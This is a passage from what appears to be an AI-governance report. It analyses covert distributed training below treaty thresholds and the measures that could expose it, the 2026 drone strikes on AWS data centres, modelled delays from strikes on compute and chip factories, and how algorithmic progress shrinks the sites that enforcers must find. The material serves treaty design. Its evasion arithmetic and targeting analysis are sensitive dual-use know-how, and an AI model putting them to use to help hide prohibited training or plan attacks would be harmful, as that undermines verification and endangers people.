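Volunteer training projects are much easier to find online, because volunteers have to learn about a project before they can join it. Covenant-72B used a public blockchain to coordinate its volunteers and a commercial storage service to pass model updates between them. A government could prosecute the organisers or order the storage company to stop serving them. The organisers might then move to another service, so such an order would be less final than cutting the power to a data centre.

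Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, gives some idea of how large these networks can become. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, which would total about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over 100 days. That is only 4% of Grok 4's training compute, but 20 times the limit in the draft treaty. Based on Folding@home and on investment in bitcoin mining equipment, Epoch AI thinks today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

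### Rahman's study of very small sites

A wealthy organisation could also own all the small machines itself. Rahman asked whether such an organisation could break existing or proposed limits using only groups of chips below the draft treaty's registration threshold, which covers groups above 16 H100e. The study assumes ordinary internet connections and up to two years of training. Its simulator extends the losses measured in published experiments to larger runs.

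| Training compute | Rule or model at that level | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute one well-designed site would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Draft treaty's ban | 2 | $1.6 million | about the same |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | EU AI Act's threshold for extra safety duties | 34 | $31 million | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Meta's largest Llama 3 model | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
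| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | California's threshold for safety reporting | about 4,700 | $3.8 billion | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The first column accounts for the efficiency lost by training at separate sites. The last column also accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the owner to train a smaller model for longer than is ideal. The memory limit hardly matters at the low end, so a group with less than $2 million could break the treaty's limit. At the high end, $3.8 billion of hardware would produce a model that a single site could match with a fifth of the compute.

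The figures in Rahman's study don't support its conclusion that distributed training could produce models as capable as those at the current frontier, if that means the leading models of late 2026. The study's largest run is equivalent to about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of efficient training, roughly a twenty-fifth of what Grok 4 used in 2025. Rahman considers that measure too harsh because developers often train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to use, but even the more generous figure of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is only a fifth of Grok 4's.

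The simulator's estimates are also less certain for large runs. Its main estimates of lost efficiency come from models with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel, but it makes some predictions for up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B did somewhat better than the simulator assumed, particularly in how far it could compress the exchanges. However, the study also assumes that the owner has enough good training data, which could make its estimates too optimistic. Rahman is confident that small sites could exceed the legal thresholds but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

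Air strikes would be of little use against a network of small training sites. At 1 kW per chip, a site with 16 H100s would draw about 16 kW and could fit in a back room. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, the ability to detect frontier training by its physical signs could erode within a decade. That ability has arguably already eroded for runs just above the treaty's limit. Frontier runs still need so many chips and so much power that the ability to detect them seems much less likely to disappear completely.

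### Rules and rewards that could expose a network

Rahman rated six ways to catch such a project. He rated three as more effective against private groups than against governments, and the other three as equally effective against both.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with checks on their location | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
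| Registration rule that also counts memory | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

The draft treaty's registration threshold is based only on computing speed, but memory also matters because it limits the size of the model that a site can train. MIRI proposes closing this gap with a broader rule that would also require owners to register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this would force a secret network to use about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and would raise the cost of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run by roughly half. Few ordinary users would have to register, since typical research workstations and single AI servers have much less memory.

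More sites would mean more technicians, any of whom might report the project. Rahman suggests rewarding them in the way the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who expose financial fraud, who receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Such a programme would have far less effect on an engineer in a secret state project, who would have to leave the country to collect the money safely.

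Investigators could also follow the spending. Rahman expects them to notice hundreds of millions of dollars in chip purchases by a private company in a market economy, even if the company split the purchases into small amounts, as money launderers do with bank deposits. But a government can hide the same spending in a military budget. Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls also remain useful, since a distributed project still has to get chips.

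Inspectors who find one site may discover evidence of the others. But the newer training methods can continue when some sites drop out, so Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites simultaneously. An attacker would have the same reason to strike them all at once, and would first need to locate them all.

### What dispersal costs the owner

One drawback of dispersing a project for safety is that training takes more compute. If 50 sites need 2.1 times as much compute as one, the owner has to train for about twice as long or find about twice as many chips. Training for longer gives investigators more time. Finding more chips is risky if inspectors are counting them, and the public figures leave only about a million H100e that investigators probably couldn't trace. The owner could at least use whatever chips it had, since Douillard and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of older and newer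 Google chips without losing quality.

Each site also needs its own power connection, cooling, backup generators, guards and spare parts, many of which buildings on a single campus could share. Purchases for 50 sites give investigators more chances to notice something odd. If one company supplied all the chillers, its order book might list every address. Using many suppliers would avoid that, but more people would then know about the project.

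The greatest weakness of spreading training over many sites may be the number of people it requires. Suppose one large campus needs 500 people, while 50 smaller sites need 30 each, or 1,500 in all. If each person has a 1 in 500 chance per year of telling a foreign government, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63% for the campus and 95% for the smaller sites. The owner could limit the damage by telling the staff at each site nothing about the others, but the people who repair the network and plan the training would still know about many of the sites.

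Outsiders who watched only the volume of network traffic would learn little. The exchanges between sites would be encrypted, and Rahman found that a large run could keep each small site's traffic below the speed of an average American household connection. A hacker who got into one site's computers could learn more, including where that site sends its changes to the model.

All of this makes it more likely that a rival discovers some part of the project. If each of 50 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, the rival would have a 92% chance of finding at least one, but on average it would find only two or three. Under a treaty, finding one undeclared site could be enough for the rival to prove a violation and demand inspections, but an attacker trying to stop the training run would still have to find most of the others.

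## What a successful strike would achieve, and for how long

If an attacker found and destroyed most of a project's sites, the time gained would depend on what the owner could save, repair or replace. The best evidence about physical damage comes from Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. These were commercial sites at known addresses, so the attacks are evidence only of how fragile a data centre can be.

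### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting.

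AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that one failure shouldn't affect them all. Iranian drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*), and customers lost rented computers, file storage and databases. The outages affected banks and payment companies (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*), as well as ride-sharing, food delivery and business software (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*).

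Two days after the attack, AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Iran then hit the company's sites again, and *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware) reported that repairs would take months. In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore anything customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The damage in Bahrain affected several zones, more than AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026).

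A few drones and missiles, without any bunker-busting bombs, put large data centres out of action for more than six months. That may overstate how long repairs take, because Iran attacked more than once and Amazon may have had little reason to hurry back into a war zone. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and could serve its customers from elsewhere. A government that badly wanted its computers back might have salvaged working servers from the damaged halls within weeks.

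Most customers also recovered long before the buildings were back in use. They restored backups in other regions or copied whatever data they could still reach. Those who lost data permanently had kept it all in one place, a mistake that the owner of a valuable AI model is unlikely to make.

*Data Center Warfare*, a June 2026 Modern War Institute analysis by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, discusses how to defend data centres. They think these sites appeal to attackers because they are large, expensive and fixed, and because one hit harms every organisation that relies on the site. An attacker can also target the power, water and data lines outside. A month after the attacks on Amazon, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 large technology companies to be legitimate military targets.

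Vogt and Kollars worry most about planned giant campuses, such as an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, because these would put so much economic and military value in a few places. They expect American and Chinese sites to be safer than those in the Gulf, since most are inside the two countries' borders, where only a very aggressive enemy would strike. They want military planners to prepare for sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes, but don't estimate how long a campus would take to recover.

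Better defences may not help much. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists reinforced buildings, jamming against drones and air defences among the options. All are expensive, and they may not be reliable against a long series of cheap drone attacks or the loss of outside power. But the UAE is now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If it builds them, Iran's strikes will have made later strikes harder.

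### What the owner would still have

Checkpoints are easy to keep out of an attacker's reach, even though they are several times larger than the finished weights. They are larger because they also include running averages that the training software keeps for every weight. In a common setup, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight, or 5.7 terabytes for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Sending it to another building over a 10-gigabit-per-second business line would take about 76 minutes, so an owner who sent a checkpoint a few times a day would lose only hours of work in a strike.

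A surviving checkpoint saves more time the later the strike comes. Suppose a project needs 58 days to repeat Grok 4's training on 100,000 H100s, and an attacker destroys 90,000 of them on day 50. With an up-to-date checkpoint, the remaining 10,000 could finish the last eight days' work in 80 days. Starting again would take them 19 months. If the training had already finished, the owner would have the model and need only enough chips to run it.

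The research methods would survive too, since researchers don't have to work in the same building as the chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement, describes a government that breaks the agreement and copies its weights and methods elsewhere just before its data centres are destroyed. That government would have a large head start in the race to rebuild over the country that bombed it.

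An attacker might be able to spoil some of these copies without destroying them. Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, which might leave the United States unwilling to trust the model with military work. The owner could go back to an older checkpoint, but would first have to decide how far back was safe. This might delay the owner longer than the physical damage would.

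Chips outside the targeted data centres matter most when nearly all other chips are gone. Under Plan A, the United States would have about 35% of the world's AI computing in 2040 and China about 20%. Each would also keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach. Forethought calculates that if all the active data centres were lost, the American lead over China would grow from roughly 2:1 to 10:1, because the United States would have far more chips in storage. A strike can therefore change which country leads as well as how fast AI develops, and the change may not favour the attacker.

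### A model of strikes on national programmes

A quantitative model published in July 2026 provides the most detailed public estimate of how much destroying computing hardware would delay American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. The results apply to whole national programmes, which are much larger than any likely covert project.

The model starts with a target, the amount of "effective" computing a country needs to reach a milestone such as superintelligence. Effective computing accounts for both hardware and methods, so if a better method halves the arithmetic needed for a given result, the same chips count for twice as much.

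The author then projects each country's hardware from an existing forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on who owns which clusters. China starts with about 14% of the world's computing power, which the author lowers to 9% on the assumption that the United States will partly close off imports, smuggling and rented chips. The author uses a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much progress on methods this hardware will allow, since researchers need chips for experiments and increasingly use AI to do the research.

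A strike destroys some of the hardware, and the delay is the extra time the country then needs to reach its goal. The scenarios differ in the share of computing destroyed, whether the attacker also hit the chip supply chain, whether it kept attacking, and whether the country's government pooled the remaining computing.

Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's computing in one round, by hitting a few dozen of its largest sites, caused surprisingly little delay. Each year's new chips add more computing than the previous year's did, so the loss soon becomes small compared with what arrives later. Attacking the factories that make and package the chips produced a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but this worked best early on, because by the time AI was close to the milestone, the country already had most of the chips it needed.

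Combining the two attacks didn't raise the peak delay much, but it kept the strikes effective for longer. Strikes were much more effective in the most severe scenario, where the attacker destroyed 90% of the computing at the start and then 90% of whatever came online each month.

As a simplified example, suppose a country's stock of AI chips would triple every year without an attack, and that destroyed factories stay shut for three years and then resume where they left off. These figures are invented, and the example ignores better methods and pooling.

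| What the attacker destroys | Delay if the project needs half the stock the country had before the strike | The same stock | 3 times the stock | 10 times the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of chips in data centres, once | 4 months | 7 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Chip factories only | none | none | 3 years | 3 years |
| Both | 3.3 years | 3.6 years | 3.2 years | 3.1 years |
| Both, and then 90% of all new chips | 4.5 years | 5.1 years | 5.1 years | 5.1 years |

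In the model, strikes delay AI development by roughly one to five years. Strikes in the last year before superintelligence never gain more than three years, because by then AI systems are improving AI methods so quickly that the targeted country needs far fewer chips. The author concludes that attacks on computing alone can delay a determined state but can't stop it.

After a strike, the government could cancel out much of even this delay by taking over other companies' chips and giving them to the leading AI developer. In the model, it gives the developer nine tenths of all surviving chips and of all chips built later, all for research. This pooling nearly eliminated the delay from the combined attack on data centres and factories.

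Suppose the leading company has a fifth of the country's computing and uses 37% of that, the model's starting figure, to serve customers. That leaves 12.6% of the national total for research. If a strike destroys 90% of the country's chips and the company receives nine tenths of the rest, it has 9% of the original total. If it uses all of that for research, its research computing has fallen by less than a third.

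An attack on factories alone could speed up the company. It would destroy no existing chips, so pooling them would raise the company's research share from 12.6% to 90%. If the chip stock would otherwise have tripled every year, the company would have more computing than it would have had in peacetime for almost two years. In one hypothetical case, China blockades Taiwan to slow American AI and frightens Washington into giving its leading developer this kind of boost.

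### Growth, software and the will to continue

The model estimates how long the delay would last if the strikes succeeded. It counts the share of chips destroyed, regardless of how many targets the attacker had to hit, and doesn't estimate the chance of getting through air defences. The author expects a serious attack to involve several dozen targets, each of which might contain several halls or power connections, and thinks a first strike by China on the United States would be almost impossible.

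The fast recovery also depends on rapid growth. In the simplified calculation, one strike delays a project that needs the country's present stock by seven months. If the stock grew by only half each year instead of tripling, the same strike would delay it by 19 months. There are reasons to expect slower growth in a country under attack. New chips need buildings with power and cooling, so chips that arrived on schedule might go unused if the strike had destroyed the halls meant for them. Brookings notes that getting a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, even though it is among the fastest countries in the world. A power plant on the site avoids the queue for the grid, but gas turbines are also in short supply.

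The assumptions about software have the opposite effect. If a strike left a project with a tenth of its chips for a year, the AI Futures Project's estimate of a sixfold slowdown implies that it would do about two months' worth of research in that time and lose ten. Across the estimate's 80% interval, the loss would range only from 8.6 to 10.5 months. The uncertainty matters much more if the chips are never replaced, because a project with a year of work left would then need anywhere from 3.5 to 8 years to finish it.

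The three-year limit on late strikes depends on an even less certain assumption, that AI will soon speed up its own development enormously. If progress stayed closer to its present pace, a project would need its lost chips for longer, so a late strike would gain more time. But an attacker would also have less reason to fear that the project was about to succeed.

The assumption about pooling probably overstates how much it would help the defender. It requires the government to seize nine tenths of the surviving chips in the same month as the attack, from companies that use them to run banks, hospitals and perhaps the armed forces. The chips would be of different types and in different cities, which would make training across them less efficient. The 12.6% calculation also spreads the damage evenly, whereas an attacker would presumably aim at the leading developer's own sites first. If pooling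 took six months, it would still help a lot, but it would no longer cancel out the effect of the strike.

The model also assumes that the state would carry on after a strike, paying whatever is needed to keep to its original building schedule. The author acknowledges that private investors might refuse to fund billion-dollar buildings that are repeatedly bombed, though a government could replace their money. The evidence from the Gulf is mixed. Amazon says it is replacing what it lost, and Vogt and Kollars report that investment is still flowing to data centres in Saudi Arabia and Oman. But Amazon has no date for reopening, and Iran has made no visible attempt to repair its bombed nuclear sites.

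Delaney gives about a 60% chance that the United States would back down if China were attacking its AI projects and the alternative were a world war. This is one person's estimate, and it assumes China is frightened enough to attack. If it is roughly right, most of the delay from a strike could come from a change of policy rather than from physical damage. The model leaves out policy changes, so it could understate what a strike achieves against a cautious government.

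It could also overstate how useful the gained time would be. The author expects an attacked government to move its AI work into hardened, scattered sites under military control. That government would have more reason to rush, less reason to negotiate, and a better idea of what the enemy could see. Two years gained by a strike would be less useful to a safety researcher than an agreed two-year pause, and a second round of strikes would probably gain less time than the first.

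### How far the model applies to a covert project

In the model, national programmes recover so quickly mainly because they keep receiving enormous numbers of new chips. A covert project can't openly order chips from Nvidia. If it had 100,000 H100e in a handful of buildings and an attacker destroyed all of them, it might have no remaining chips to pool and very few new ones arriving.

Past smuggling rates give a rough idea of how long a project could take to replace its chips. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China in 2025 works out at about 40,000 H100e a month. The table shows the replacement time if a project received all of that flow or a tenth of it. These times exclude finding a new building and connecting everything.

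| Chips lost | All of the 2025 flow | A tenth of the flow |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | about a week | 2.5 months |
| 100,000 H100e | 2.5 months | 25 months |
| 500,000 H100e | about a year | more than 10 years |

The second column is probably closer to the truth for a large project, since ordinary companies also want smuggled chips and the strike would have put every dealer under suspicion. Under a treaty with inspectors at the factories, the flow of smuggled chips might be smaller still. Plan A expects a cheating government to set aside most of its hidden chips before the agreement begins, so any lost in a strike would be very hard to replace. A strike that found everything could delay such a project by several years, longer than most of the attacks in the July model would.

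A country with a large AI industry has another way to recover. China, for example, could move its secret project onto its ordinary companies' hundreds of thousands of chips, which the strike didn't damage. It would have to take these chips from their current users. If inspectors were monitoring them, it would also have to break the treaty openly, though the bombing might already have ended the treaty. The attacker would then face a national programme like the one in the model, with dozens of large sites in a nuclear-armed country. A small country whose few chips were all in the secret project couldn't recover this way.

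How much an attacker has to destroy depends on what they want to prevent. If an attack on a 10,000-chip hall left a tenth of the chips working, the surviving 1,000 would need 12 days to exceed the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but 16 years to repeat Grok 4's training. The strike would therefore be a near-total success against a project trying to match the leading companies, but almost useless for enforcing the treaty's limit.

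The attacker may also not know which of these it has achieved. Satellite images can show a collapsed roof, but not whether the owner removed 1,000 working chips that night or had already moved half of the chips to an undiscovered site. A government that counted on a two-year delay might get only a few months. It would be wise to keep looking for new sites from the day after the strike, when its opponent would know that its previous methods of hiding had failed.

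### Data centres or chip factories

An attacker that couldn't find a hidden data centre could hit the factories that supply it, which are much easier to find. According to the July model, the world has at most about ten of the most advanced chip and packaging plants. Destroying them would probably cut the production of new AI computing by more than 90% for years, even if ASML, the memory makers and the other suppliers escaped damage.

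These factories are hard to replace and easy to disrupt. Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay much older than the present boom, that few people appreciated how fragile they were, and that a war between China and Taiwan would at least interrupt deliveries to the rest of the world. Production can also be disrupted without an attack on the factories. The war with Iran kept Qatar from exporting liquid helium, which chipmakers use to cool their machines, and the country produces more than 38% of the world's helium, according to Small Wars Journal.

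Against a covert project, though, an attack on factories does nothing to the chips the project already has. If the hidden site holds enough chips for the forbidden training run, the owner can finish the run without the factories. In the simplified calculation, too, losing the factories causes no delay to a project that needs only the computing its country already has. Destroying factories helps most in combination with a strike on the chips themselves, because the owner then can't replace them.

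An attack on TSMC would also hurt nearly everyone else. American data centres depend on the company, as do many of the smugglers who supply China, so China would damage its own supply by attacking it. The United States would have no reason to bomb a factory it depends on, and could cut off exports instead. It might want to destroy the plants of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, but that would mean attacking major industrial sites on the Chinese mainland to stop a project that might be in one building.

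Forethought raises this problem about Plan A, which tries to make retaliation easy. The plan would put American data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones in Canada, within American reach. Forethought argues that retaliation would have to destroy factories too, because the country that broke the agreement could otherwise rebuild very quickly. By the 2030s, it might also have to destroy robots that could build new factories. Each side would then be threatening to destroy most of the other's physical economy and expecting to lose its own in return. Forethought doubts that a president would carry out this threat, and points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift some export controls, even though keeping them would have been a far smaller sacrifice.

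The July model implies that an attack on factories should come early, before a country has installed the chips it needs, but the evidence of danger is weakest then. By the time a government had proof that a rival was close to superintelligence, most of the relevant chips would have left the factory. Inspectors who counted chips at the factory could act much earlier, because refusing to release a shipment requires far less evidence than starting a war. They could also block replacement chips after a strike on a hidden site, as long as the owner hadn't stored any spares.

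## How falling compute needs change the size and number of targets

The largest sites that an attacker would have to destroy keep growing. Colossus 2 has 11 times the computing capacity of the leading site of September 2024. But the site needed to train a model of any fixed ability keeps shrinking, because researchers find better methods and chipmakers get more computing out of each watt.

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability can fall while the largest facilities keep growing, because the leading developers mostly use better methods to build more capable models rather than to build the same models with less compute. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national project that would draw 7.4 GW, about seven times as much as the largest campus uses for computing today and too large to hide. A covert project that had to keep up with the leaders would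 also need to grow and would become easier to find, while one that only had to reach a fixed level of ability would become easier to hide every year.

### How fast training methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed to get the same result falls over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute required for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that it fell about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold.

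These estimates are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they measure different things. Epoch AI compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and its 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues measured how quickly the price of using openly available models fell, adjusting for falling hardware prices. The price of using a model can fall faster than the cost of training one. Amodei's figure was a guess, though he had access to a leading company's private results.

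Experiments on small models suggest slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of the publicly known training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training techniques cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. However, the largest of these models took only 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and the tests were fairly easy. Patel and Han also used only public methods, so they couldn't measure the effect of methods that companies keep secret.

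At the other extreme, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold annual gains inside AI companies. Nobody has published data confirming them.

### What OpenAI's falling loss means

The most striking recent evidence of faster progress comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki wants developers to use this measure to set shared safety limits.

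METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then analysed the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

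The compute needed for a fixed capability isn't necessarily falling seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company trains a bigger model on more chips. A small covert project can't copy that part of the improvement. Suppose each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.04 (an invented figure). A fall of 0.156 would then be worth a 15-fold increase in compute. If OpenAI had made its training runs five times larger over the year, better methods would account for the remaining threefold gain, which is roughly the usual estimate. If it had made them 15 times larger, better methods would account for none of the gain.

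OpenAI probably did scale up its pretraining. gw (2026), in the LessWrong comment *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A slow period followed by catching up would produce a sharp bend even if research had advanced steadily. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend is a measurement artefact, but doubts it. OpenAI has acknowledged that the sample of test text is small.

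Loss also misses one way small projects can improve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a similar curve for Anthropic and notes that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares models that anyone can download and that have the same pretraining loss. Newer ones were still more capable, and they improved 52% as fast as the best downloadable models overall (95% range 35% to 75%). A covert project could therefore start from an existing model and improve it without a large pretraining run. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

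Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, at about the time developers began making models reason at length before answering. Some of that gain comes from using more chips to run the model. A small site might train such a model but be able to run only a few copies.

The OpenAI data are therefore a reason to worry that the compute needed for a given capability will fall faster than the older estimates imply, but calculating a new rate would require OpenAI to publish how much compute each model took.

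### Computing per watt

Better chips also shrink a site, though more slowly than better methods do. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing per watt of leading AI chips grows about 1.4-fold a year. Its figures for whole sites are roughly consistent with this. A site full of H100s needs about 1.45 kW per chip, while Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. This is a 1.7-fold improvement in around two years, or 1.3-fold a year.

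A covert project benefits from newer chips only if it can get them. One that set its chips aside before a treaty began would still be running the same hardware five years later. A project limited to Huawei's chips would initially need more than twice as much power, but if methods improve threefold a year, they would offset that disadvantage in only about eight months.

### From 100 MW to 10 MW

The time a site takes to shrink follows from the two rates:

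Years = log(old power ÷ new power) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needs × yearly gain in computing per watt)

If compute needs fall threefold a year and the chips stay the same, a 100 MW requirement falls to 10 MW in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). If chips also become 1.4 times more efficient each year, the power requirement falls 4.2-fold a year and reaches 10 MW in about 1.6 years. With the 1.3-fold improvement implied by Colossus 2, it would take 1.7 years. The time therefore depends little on the exact hardware trend and much more on the rate of algorithmic progress.

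| Yearly fall in compute needs | Where the rate comes from | Years from 100 MW to 10 MW, same chips | Years if chips improve 1.4-fold a year | Power needed after three years, same chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han's small models | 3.6 | 2.4 | 15 MW |
| 2.8-fold | Epoch AI's eight-month halving | 2.2 | 1.7 | 4.4 MW |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 MW |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 MW |
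| 10-fold | Rumours about leading companies | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 MW |

Even the slowest of these rates would, in less than four years, shrink a 100 MW project to the size at which satellite searches become unreliable. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took as much compute to train as 100,000 H100s can supply in 58 days. If compute needs fall threefold each year, an equally capable model would now need about 21,000 H100s for the same 58 days, and 10,000 by late summer 2027.

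A project with a small site can also gain by waiting. Repeating Grok 4's training on 10,000 H100s would take 19 months with 2025 methods. If the owner waited a year for better methods, the run would take a little over six months. It would finish at about the same time, but searchers would have only a third as long to notice the site running.

Falling compute needs also increase the number of sites an attacker must destroy. With the methods of 2025, an owner who had divided 500,000 H100e among 50 sites of 10 MW each would have had to link at least ten of them to train a model like Grok 4 in 58 days. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, three sites would be enough today, and by the late summer of 2027 any one of the 50 could train the model alone, without methods for training across distant sites. An attacker would then have to destroy all 50, and with a 95% chance of finding and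 destroying each one, would have only about an 8% chance of succeeding.

More owners could also afford such a site, since a tenth of the power means roughly a tenth of the construction cost. There would be more places to check as well. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, compared with at most about 1,325 above 10 MW. Neither figure includes factories or warehouses that might conceal a data centre.

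### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the level at which it stops working, which they usually express in FLOP or facility size. They divide treaty enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. Each task can have a different breaking point.

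As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first method to fail. It stops working at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner doesn't conceal the site, and possibly at up to 100,000 if the owner does. Monitoring known chips has no obvious minimum, because inspectors watch each chip individually, but it costs more as more owners become able to break the rules. Tracking new chips should also keep working as long as so few factories can make them.

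If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to find hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. An early treaty would therefore be easier to enforce than a late one, because fewer chips would exist and the sites to find would be larger.

A proposed limit may be above or below the breaking point. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that give numbers: Scher and colleagues' draft treaty; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last two also cap how fast a group of chips may compute. The table converts these speeds into numbers of H100s, at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per H100.

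| Proposal | Training ban starts at | Cap on computing speed | Licensing or monitoring starts at | H100s that could reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | none | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or more than 16 H100s | about 120 (0.1 MW) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | none | not given | about 1,200 (1.2 MW) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 100 H100s | about 120,000 (120 MW) |
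| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 1,000 H100s | about 120,000 (120 MW) |

A site that could break the highest limits within 100 days would be large enough to find from orbit, but one that could break the lowest would fit in a container or two, so Scher and colleagues must rely on locating the chips themselves. They cap the number of chips outside monitored sites at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This cap fits their training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP fairly well, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach it. But the same chips could reach their separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training of an existing model in 72 days.

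A fixed limit on training compute becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their limit will become more capable, perhaps much more, as methods and data improve. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the limit. If compute needs fall by two-thirds each year, a developer could have matched R1 within the limit by the spring of 2026.

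Negotiators could lower the limit each year to hold capability steady, but at the same rate, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> after five years. One H100 could perform that much computing in 48 days. Inspectors would then have to account for every chip, perhaps including consumer graphics chips. A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would fall only to about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in five years, which would still take 16 H100s more than eight years.

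### Gains that appear only at large scale

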